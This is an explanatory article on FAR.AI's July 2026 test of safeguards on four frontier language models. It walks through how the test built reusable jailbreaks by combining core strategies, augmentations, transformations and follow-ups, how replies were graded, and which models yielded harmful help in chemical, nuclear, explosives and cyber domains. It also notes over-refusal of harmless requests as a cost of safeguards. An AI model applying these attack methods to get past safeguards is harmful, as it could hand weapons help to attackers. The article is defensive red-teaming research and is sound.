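# Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro safeguards broken for under $300 in FAR.AI's July 2026 test

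## What FAR.AI tested and announced in July 2026

On July 29, 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of the safeguards on four leading AI models. FAR.AI found reusable attacks against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 per attack found, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

All four are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The information they provide about chemistry, biology and computer security helps researchers and students, but it could also help someone planning an attack. FAR.AI wanted to know how much such a person would have to spend to get dependable help from each model. It tested the models in five risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

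FAR.AI released the results as a public ranking, the AI Security Leaderboard. It also published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, a set of common attacks that it thinks every leading model should withstand. In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argued that a ranking was necessary because developers had mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the one before it. Readers can use such comparisons to judge whether a company is improving, but not how it compares with a competitor.

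### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Other safeguards sit outside the model, including filters that check what the user sends and what the model writes back, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers. Many of these filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block an exchange when it looks dangerous. Anthropic also counts access controls, which limit who may use a model, among its safeguards.

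FAR.AI tested the models through their APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send requests to another. Companies use APIs to build products on a model, and testers use them to send thousands of questions automatically. The developers of the models in this test all keep them on their own servers, so they can inspect each request and answer. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run. FAR.AI's results therefore describe each model together with whatever defences its provider had placed around it.

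A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks may work on one question and fail on the next. Someone trying to make a weapon has many questions, and finding a new jailbreak for each one would take a lot of work and produce failed attempts that might draw the provider's attention. A reusable jailbreak removes most of that work, because the attacker finds it once and then puts new questions into it. The attacker can also share it with others.

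In this test, FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as one reusable attack that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one risk domain. An attack that worked on half of the biology questions and half of the cyber questions would not count.

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat reusable attacks as more serious. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited outside researchers that September to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of its chemical and biological safety questions, each time from a clean chat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one unlocks something probably harmless that the company blocks out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. OpenAI required ten answers out of ten, FAR.AI required three in four,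 and Anthropic's description gives no number, so a company's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model may rest on a different test from FAR.AI's.

### The models and the dates

FAR.AI tested seven models in two rounds, and its headline comparison uses the newest one from each company.

| Developer | Headline model | Tested in the week of | Older model, tested in the week of June 29 |
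|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | July 13 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 13 | GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 29 | none |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | July 13 | Grok 4.3 |

Elon Musk formed SpaceXAI by combining his AI developer, xAI, with his rocket company, SpaceX. Some accounts of the test still call the combined company xAI.

FAR.AI needed a second round of testing because the models were released at different times. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and FAR.AI could test it by mid-July. Grok 4.3 was still SpaceXAI's latest public model in the week of June 29, so Grok 4.5 came out between the two rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already Google's latest public model when testing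 began, and FAR.AI did not replace it with a newer one.

Google's result is therefore about two weeks older than the other three. The gap probably matters little, since Google's flagship was the same model in both rounds. But a provider can change a model's filters without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 at the start of July.

FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and repair weaknesses. The public version leaves out operational details of the successful attacks, but governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full text. FAR.AI put its technical report on the leaderboard's website at the launch on July 29, posted it to a public preprint server on August 5, and later replaced that copy with a revised version. It promised to add new models as they appeared, so the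 July figures apply to these systems as of summer 2026.

### Who FAR.AI is, and who pays for it

FAR.AI is a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, and led by chief executive Adam Gleave. It began in 2022 under another charity's legal umbrella and incorporated that October. Much of its work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. It also runs workshops and gives grants to other researchers. According to *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, a page on FAR.AI's website, a $12 million grant from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy pays for these grants.

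In January 2026 FAR.AI announced that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, enough to plan an expansion from 15 researchers to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names the principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy
- Schmidt Sciences
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology
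- the AI Safety Fund

One grant seems to account for most of the money. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces a September 2025 entry in which Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 for FAR.AI over three years.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the AI Safety Fund, alongside several philanthropies. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that now manages the fund. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists FAR.AI among 11 recipients that together received more than $5 million. Three of the four companies in the ranking have therefore contributed to a fund that supports FAR.AI, while the fourth, SpaceXAI, is not listed among the contributors. Nemesys Insights, one of two firms that supplied experts to review FAR.AI's test questions, received a grant in the same round.

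FAR.AI's 2025 newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes testing GPT-5 with OpenAI before release. FAR.AI judged the new safeguards stronger than those on OpenAI's earlier o3 model but still bypassed every real-time safeguard, and OpenAI addressed the weakness before launch. FAR.AI also found critical flaws in the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and worked with the company to reduce them.

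In a separate study, FAR.AI measured how readily models would try to persuade simulated users on harmful subjects such as incitement and radicalisation. Many models complied without a jailbreak. FAR.AI reported the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that newer versions of their models made such attempts far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI did not mention comparable work with xAI in its newsletter.

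FAR.AI is paid for some of this work. According to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical and caps revenue from them at 10% of its annual total. It may sign non-disclosure agreements covering work on unreleased models, but it promises never to accept terms that limit what it can say about public ones. It also promises to disclose when paid consulting has informed its research. In the acknowledgements for the July test, FAR.AI thanked Nemesys Insights and Cyber Sierra, the two firms that supplied reviewers, and named no developer as a funder.

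The funding ties give little reason to doubt the ranking, since FAR.AI depends far more on one philanthropic funder than on any AI company, and Google, which contributes to the AI Safety Fund, did badly. The direct collaboration is a greater concern. Anthropic and OpenAI have had FAR.AI's testers probe their safeguards and report what they found, and some of what those testers know presumably went into the attacks used in July. A company that had already fixed similar weaknesses would be expected to do well. Its safeguards would still be real, but they could look somewhat stronger against FAR.AI's attacks than against those of other attackers.

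FAR.AI also has a limited commercial interest, because it sells red-teaming and a developer that ranks low has a reason to hire red-teamers. The better protection against both problems is that outsiders can examine the method and that FAR.AI sent the same attacks to each company's model.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Seven weeks before FAR.AI published, a dispute over jailbreaks took one of the four models off the market. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

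On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either version. The order covered people inside the United States as well as outside it, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the Commerce Department issued the order using export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time (*15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison, 2026).

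The main stated reason for the order was fear of jailbreaks. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specifics, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

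It is unclear how serious this was. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told *The Atlantic* that it showed ordinary defensive work, "the model working as intended", a remark Willison quoted. Anthropic gave her the report, but she said the company was not paying her. Relations between the company and the administration may also have played a part. Willison pointed to an Axios article that blamed personality clashes, and Bove noted a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

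The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and it lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, a little under three weeks after it went offline, with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

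FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, with the extra classifier in place. That classifier targets one kind of cybersecurity request, so it is unlikely to explain why Fable 5 also resisted attacks in chemistry or biology. The July result does not contradict the Amazon report. Anthropic described the June bypass as narrow and said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch. FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least three quarters of a domain's requests, so a model could pass its test and still have gaps the size of the one that led to Fable 5 being taken offline.

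## How the test was designed and graded

FAR.AI assembled 1,500 attacks from a list of known techniques, used them to send harmful requests to each model, and had another AI model grade the replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes each step and gives the graders' error rates, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning.

### The attacks

FAR.AI's list has 67 techniques. Most came from research papers, public code repositories and the online communities where people trade jailbreaks, and FAR.AI's staff devised a few themselves. They rewrote most of the borrowed ones, because developers often block the exact wording of a prompt once it has spread. The techniques fall into four classes:

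- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request
- 21 augmentations, which add material around the request to make the model more willing to comply
- 17 transformations, which change the form of the text, for example by encoding it
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply

Every attack has one core strategy. It also has at most one transformation, because models often cannot understand text that has gone through several. The 21 augmentations combine more freely. Including or omitting each one gives about two million combinations (2 to the power of 21), and the choice of the other parts multiplies that number. After ruling out invalid combinations, FAR.AI counted more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that few of the techniques work alone.

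FAR.AI could not run 100 million attacks, so it took two samples. For the random search, it spread 1,000 attacks evenly over the core strategies (about 43 each) and chose everything else at random. For the expert-guided search, one experienced tester specified 500 attacks, also spread evenly over the core strategies. The tester regularly included techniques with a good record and left out those that rarely help, but did not tailor the attacks to any model or risk domain.

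The random search estimates how common working attacks are, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any exist. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the 100 million possible attacks would pass the same test, but that still allows for up to about 300,000. The expert-guided search partly addresses this by looking where attacks are more likely to work, but it depends on one person's judgement. Another tester might have chosen a better or worse set of 500 attacks, and without a second set, FAR.AI can't measure how much the choice matters.

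All 1,500 attacks are static, meaning FAR.AI fixed them in advance. An attack with a follow-up message is still static, because the message is the same whatever the model replies. In a dynamic attack, the attacker sees how the model responds, changes the attack and tries again. FAR.AI left out dynamic attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have cost too much across so many attacks and requests. They would also have gone beyond a minimum standard, since they can be much more powerful, as Gleave told Cognitive Revolution.

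Leaving them out probably matters most for the models that did well, since static attacks tend to stall against strong safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that every frontier system remained vulnerable, although some took hours to break and others only minutes. Including them could also change how the models rank. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compares attack success rates in single exchanges with those in longer conversations. The difference ranged from about −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other.

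### The harmful requests

FAR.AI prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 for each risk domain. In each domain, 36 requests are technical and 36 are plainer.

The technical set, called DeepHarm, consists of requests for specific details that have little use outside a weapon or an attack. The requests do not state a harmful purpose. FAR.AI wanted the information itself to be dangerous, because an attacker can easily leave the purpose out.

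To write the requests, FAR.AI's staff divided each domain into six subjects. For each subject, they gave a short description and two examples to a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model drafted 15 requests per subject, 450 in all, and refined them in up to three rounds. Three other open-weight models then rated the drafts, since proprietary models often refused to. Staff reviewed the drafts the raters disagreed on, and chose six per subject.

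Two outside experts reviewed each of the resulting 180 requests. They judged whether the request made scientific sense, whether the harm went beyond the ordinary concerns about knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, and whether someone could make the request sound innocent without changing what it asked for. FAR.AI used the experts' suggestions to revise requests that fell short.

The plainer set, called Propensity, contains requests that are less technical and have an obviously harmful aim. For chemistry, biology and cyber, FAR.AI started from an earlier dataset and kept only the examples its creators had labelled maximally unsafe. It had the DeepSeek model write similar requests for the other two domains. FAR.AI checked the set for duplicates and requests that made no technical sense, but did not send it to outside experts.

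To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack must succeed on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests. Neither the technical set nor the plain set has more than 36 requests, so an attack must work on both kinds to qualify.

FAR.AI also checked that the models would normally refuse these requests. It sent each request ten times with no attack, and counted the model as complying with it if any reply gave the harmful help. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15, all from the technical set. Some earlier research used prompts that models refused much less reliably. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined another study's 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that many were harmless. Models in that study had answered 31% to 52% of the prompts without any attack.

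In a second check, FAR.AI asked the four models to classify each request as harmful or safe, and they classified all but one of 1,440 as harmful. This is weaker evidence than it looks because FAR.AI counted a blocked question as a "harmful" answer, so a filter that blocked every mention of a subject would get a perfect score.

The experts agreed least about chemistry and explosives. Many materials and procedures in these domains have ordinary industrial or educational uses, so a bad purpose is harder to infer when the request does not state one. Both experts still gave most of the disputed requests at least a medium rating for viability and misuse. But a few may be questions that a model could reasonably answer, which would make an attack look more successful than it was. The plainer requests limit this problem, because an attack that succeeded on every technical request in a domain but on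 none of the plainer ones would score only 50%.

### The three stages

FAR.AI first used a smaller test to remove most of the attacks that failed, then tried the remaining attacks on all 360 requests. Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have taken 540,000 trials per model.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Pass mark | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 24, all new | 50% | 12 |
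| 3 | All 72 | 75% | 54 |

Each stage used equal numbers of technical and plainer requests. FAR.AI scored every domain separately, so it could drop an attack in biology but keep testing it in cyber against the same model. The first stage took 60,000 trials per model, about a ninth of the full number.

The low pass mark in the first stage allows for bad luck. An attack that truly works 75% of the time should succeed on about six of eight requests, but it could easily succeed on only four or five. It has about a 97% chance of at least four successes, so the first stage would wrongly remove it only about 3% of the time. An attack that works half the time would also pass the first stage about 64% of the time, but it would almost never reach 54 successes out of 72 in the final stage.

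The 72 requests in the final stage include the 32 from the earlier stages, so an attack that did well on those by chance may keep a slight advantage. The effect should be small because the earlier pass marks were well below 75%.

FAR.AI gave each attack one try per request on every model. This makes the comparison cleaner, because success rates rise quickly when attackers can keep trying. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared one method allowed 392 tries per prompt with another allowed one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A real attacker can repeat a failed request, though, so an attack that falls short of 75% in this test might still be useful.

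### The graders

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the replies. It set up three graders, each giving a score between 0 and 1.

| Grader | What it measures | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How fully the reply gives the harmful help requested | 0.75 |
| Relevance | How closely the reply addresses the attacker's request | 0.75 |
| Rubric | The share of listed harmful details that the reply contains | 0.5 |

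A reply had to reach all three scores to count as a success. Simpler methods, such as checking whether a reply opens by agreeing to help, have become unreliable. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which answer a dangerous question with only the safe information. A crude grader would count such a reply as a successful attack.

Each request has a rubric, which lists the points a harmful answer would be expected to contain. FAR.AI made each rubric by collecting ten answers from the jailbroken DeepSeek model and extracting the main points. It set the threshold at 0.5 because the lists are broad and a reply can be dangerous without covering everything. This method favours replies that resemble DeepSeek's, so a good answer that took a different approach could lose marks. An incorrect answer that covered the expected points could also pass,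 because none of the three graders checks whether the information is correct.

To see how well the graders worked, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. They were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the replies and generally agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance).

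| | Humans: success | Humans: no success |
|---|---|---|
| Graders: success | 188 | 8 |
| Graders: no success | 58 | 346 |

The graders and the humans agreed on 89.0% of the replies. The graders passed 8 of the 354 replies that humans considered failures, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. They missed 58 of the 246 that humans considered successes, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. The false-negative rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber.

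These figures include a correction. At first, the graders and humans disagreed on 84 replies, so the agreement rate was 86%. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with the graders on 18. The review covered only disagreements, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

An agreement rate of 89.0% is about what a good automated grader achieves. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published graders on the same human-labelled replies. On one dataset, the best three agreed with the humans 88% to 92% of the time. Graders that broke the judgement into parts generally did better than those that gave a single verdict, which supports FAR.AI's use of a rubric.

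Other graders have done much worse. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers considered only 1,437 of 6,642 replies from four open-weight models harmful, though an automated grader had marked them all as harmful. Some of the attacks in that study generate many replies and keep the one a grader rates most harmful, so they tend to select replies that the grader has misjudged. FAR.AI's attacks did not do this, and humans agreed with its graders on 188 of the 196 replies the graders had passed. There is therefore little reason to think that false positives explain the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI reported.

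### How missed successes affect the count

False negatives are a bigger problem because they make the test harder for an attack to pass. If the graders miss 23.6% of the successes of the attack that truly works 75% of the time, and count 2.3% of its failures as successes, they will record a success rate of about 58%. The attack's chance of passing the first stage then falls from 97% to about 79%, and it will almost certainly fail the last stage.

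The table applies the same calculation to other attacks. It treats each request as an independent trial and gives the chance of reaching the pass mark in that stage alone.

| True success rate | Stage 1, perfect graders | Stage 1, actual error rates | Stage 3, perfect graders | Stage 3, actual error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 39% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 75% | 97% | 79% | 56% | Under 1% |
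| 90% | Over 99% | 93% | Over 99% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 67% |

On these figures, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to average a 75% score from the graders. In biology, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% and would usually fail the final stage.

That is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the graders miss the same share of successes for every attack. The sample cannot be used to check this assumption. FAR.AI chose 400 of the 600 replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that the graders had passed about half of them. Humans found 58 successes (28%) among the 206 replies that the graders had failed. If the same share of a strong attack's failed replies were successes, an attack that the graders scored at 75% would really work about 80% of the time. The effective pass mark could therefore be from about 80% to 98%.

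The biology estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 successful replies, and the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 23% to 46%. Some attacks passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3, so passing was possible. Still, FAR.AI's counts are probably too low, and finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber.

### Whether the comparison was fair

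FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had tested the four models "under identical conditions". The attacks, requests and graders were the same, but the reasoning level and maximum reply length differed. The reasoning level controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Reply length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Reasoning level in stage 1 | Maximum reply, in tokens |
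|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Medium | 128,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 128,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | High | 30,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 8,192 |

More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, according to Timm and colleagues, because the model has more chance to detect the attack and the provider has more text to monitor. FAR.AI set reasoning to medium for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because both models had done well in pilot tests, and planned to switch to high for any attack that reached the later stages. The lower setting should have made these two models easier to break, so it does not explain why they withstood the attacks.

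The shorter limit could have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro by cutting off harmful replies. But FAR.AI found possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1% of cases under that limit, and even those replies were mostly complete. It seems neither setting could have changed the ranking.

The graders could also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this happens with a simple formula. If an attack truly works at rate *a*, the measured success rate will on average be:

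measured rate = (share of successes detected × *a*) + (false-positive rate × (1 − *a*))

Two models with the same true rate will get different scores if the grader makes different errors on their replies. In one of their examples, attacks work half the time on both models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the grader's errors are more often failed attacks counted as successes on the first model and successful attacks counted as failures on the second.

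FAR.AI's figures allow a comparison of grading errors on two models. The graders missed 24.7% of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3, with false-positive rates of 4.6% and 3.0%. If an attack truly worked half the time on each model, the graders would report a success rate of about 40% for both, so grading errors seem to affect the two models' scores about equally.

The evidence that the graders were accurate is weaker for the other companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model in the headline comparison on which FAR.AI checked the graders directly. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it checked them on the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, not on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Humans found no successful attacks in 100 random replies from each older model after the second review, so the graders are unlikely to have missed large numbers of successes on those two models.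 But because the samples contained no successes, FAR.AI could not measure how often the graders would miss one in a reply from an Anthropic or OpenAI model.

FAR.AI also tested the models only through chat requests sent to the API. It did not test consumer apps or agents (systems that let a model use tools and carry out a task over many steps). A company may use different safeguards for each of these, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends separate results for each major way a company offers a model. Similarly, the evaluation group SecureBio says it tests unreleased models as close as possible to the form customers will use, including their tools and reasoning settings. FAR.AI's results are most relevant to someone with API access and may not hold for someone using the Grok or Gemini app.

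The test also leaves out defences that work over a longer period. A provider may close an account that keeps sending dangerous requests, even if some of the replies get through. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that such bans are weak because people can easily buy new accounts, so this omission may not matter much yet. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats access controls as a separate kind of safeguard and recommends several kinds of evidence, including attacks by human testers and tests on fixed sets of requests.

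Finally, FAR.AI did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. A model that blocked every question about chemistry would do perfectly in the chemical domain but be useless to a chemistry student. GovAI recommends that developers also report false alarms on harmless prompts. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now includes them in its ranking, and its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. FAR.AI's test covers only harmful requests, so a model could rank high on its leaderboard partly because it refuses too much.

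## How many attacks worked, and in which domains

FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four headline models and none in the other two. The table shows how many attacks passed all three stages in at least one domain, with the success rate and its 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Random search (1,000 attacks) | Expert-guided search (500 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63, or 6.3% (5.0–8.0%) | 385, or 77.0% (73.1–80.5%) |
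| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18, or 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) | 231, or 46.2% (41.9–50.6%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The intervals for the random search estimate how common working attacks are among all the combinations FAR.AI could have built. One person chose the 500 attacks in the expert-guided search, so those intervals only show roughly how much the result might vary if the same tester wrote another 500 in the same way.

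Some press reports gave totals of 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals correctly add the results of the two searches (63 + 385 and 18 + 231), but they depend on how many attacks of each kind FAR.AI chose to run. If it had run 1,000 expert-guided attacks and 500 random ones, the totals would have been much higher for the same safeguards.

If the success rates from the random search hold across all of the more than 100 million possible attacks, almost two million would work on Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.8%) and about six million on Grok 4.5. Many of these would be close variants of one another. Still, blocking the 249 or 448 attacks that FAR.AI found would leave nearly all the others working, so the companies need defences that cover whole classes of attack.

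Grok 4.5's safeguards were clearly weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert-guided one. Much of this drop occurs because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and Grok's was already 77% in the expert-guided search. Odds (the number of attacks that worked for each one that failed) have no upper limit. Grok's odds were 3.7 times Gemini's in the random search and 3.9 times in the expert-guided one, so by this measure the gap hardly changed.

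### Biology and the other domains

In the random search, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four domains: chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It found none in biology for either model, and the expert-guided search found none there for Grok 4.5 either.

The evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro's biology result under expert guidance is less direct, but it also points to zero. In their cost tables, Timm and colleagues mark biology as a domain where no tested attack was universal for Gemini, though those tables may cover only the random search. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that the broadest jailbreaks worked in four domains, as we would expect if nothing worked in biology. He also said FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks in biology, but he had just been describing Claude Fable 5 and may have meant only that model.

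No attack on Grok 4.5 met FAR.AI's own standard in biology, but FAR.AI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough to develop an attack on the model that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". The $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that qualifies in at least one domain, and the attacks from the random search tended to qualify in only one. The quoted claim could be true in a weak sense if an attack obtained a few harmful biology answers without reaching 75%. But a reader would probably take it to mean that $58 buys dependable help with biological weapons, which FAR.AI did not find.

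Biology appears to have been much better protected than the other domains. Attackers may still have been able to get some biological help from these models, because the graders missed a larger share of successful replies in biology than in any other domain.

The other four domains are harder to rank. Chemistry was the cheapest domain to break on Grok 4.5 by one of FAR.AI's cost estimates, and cyber was the cheapest by the other, at an average of $24 per universal jailbreak. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on the random search against Grok 4.5 (63 universal jailbreaks at an average of $58 each). If a fifth of that went on cyber, the search found about 30 universal jailbreaks there, nearly half of the total. The true number could be higher, because domains with more promising attacks needed more testing, and so more money, in the later stages.

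The chemical and explosives results deserve a little more caution because the experts disagreed about those requests, and the graders wrongly passed more replies in chemistry than in any other domain. The finding that both models are weak does not depend on these results, since both also had universal jailbreaks in the radiological and nuclear domain and in cyber.

### Why biology held up better

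In his introduction to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode, host Nathan Labenz said automated testing had broken Grok's and Gemini's safeguards across domains, with biology as the exception. He asked Gleave why two companies that could protect biology had not protected the other domains.

Gleave stressed that he did not know what had happened inside the companies. His main explanation was that developers had started with biology, the focus of their early voluntary commitments. He estimated that safeguards need about a year of testing and repair before they are ready for a released model. A small safety team might never have reached chemical, radiological or explosive weapons. The companies are now working hard on cyber, he said, but have had less time.

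He also thought harmful requests might be easier to separate from harmless ones in biology. SecureBio has sorted biological questions into those anyone may ask, those suitable only for trusted users, and those a model should never answer. Chemistry is harder to divide this way. International conventions publicly name the main chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, and that knowledge has many ordinary industrial uses.

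This second explanation can't account for much of the result. Even an attack that succeeded on every technical request in chemistry would also have had to succeed on half of the plain, openly harmful ones to qualify. A company can refuse someone who has just described a plan to hurt people without drawing a precise line between legitimate and illegitimate chemistry. Gleave made the same point and concluded that the developers had not tried very hard in these domains.

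If he is right, the weaknesses should be fairly easy to repair, because both companies' systems already blocked most biology requests before the model wrote an answer, even when FAR.AI used no attack. Extending that approach to chemistry or explosives would mean writing new examples, paying experts to check them, and accepting more refusals of harmless questions. It would be harder in cyber, where the companies earn money from programmers whose legitimate requests can look like an attacker's.

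### What the expert added

Timm and colleagues wrote that expert guidance produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The count was about 6 times as high for Grok 4.5 and 13 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the expert-guided search had only half as many attacks, its success rate per attack was about 12 times as high for Grok 4.5 and 26 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

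Gleave described much of the tester's contribution as common sense. A random combination may contain several techniques that do the same job, while an experienced tester picks ones that work in different ways. The tester also knows from earlier projects which version of a technique tends to work better. Each choice may help only a little, but the gains multiply. In Gleave's example, three choices that each make an attack 20% more effective would together raise its success rate by about 73%.

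That is much less than 12 or 26 times, but FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it worked on at least 75% of requests. An attack that works on 45% of requests would start to count if its success rate rose by 73%, to about 78%. A moderate improvement across many attacks can therefore greatly increase the number of universal jailbreaks.

The expert's attacks were also broader, with many more qualifying in three or four domains, although the tester had not designed them for any particular domain. Part of the reason may be that they were stronger. An attack that reaches 95% in one domain can do somewhat worse in another and still pass the 75% threshold, while one that barely reaches 75% will probably fall short. This breadth may matter little to a single attacker. Gleave pointed out that people who write ransomware usually don't build bombs, which is why FAR.AI scores each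 domain separately. Breadth matters more when attackers share their methods, since one attack could then serve several kinds of user.

FAR.AI also checked whether the random and expert-guided searches had found the same weaknesses. For each search, it ranked the ten combinations of model and domain (Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five domains each) by average attack success rate. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the expert tended to do best where random attacks had already done best. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert had exploited the same weak points more effectively and had not uncovered different ones.

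FAR.AI's data on individual techniques support this. The random search included each technique independently of the others, so FAR.AI could estimate a technique's effect by comparing the success rates of attacks with and without it. The expert's judgement, formed on earlier projects, largely agreed with the results. The five techniques that the expert favoured most, relative to random selection, all raised the success rate, while five that the expert never used had almost no effect or lowered it.

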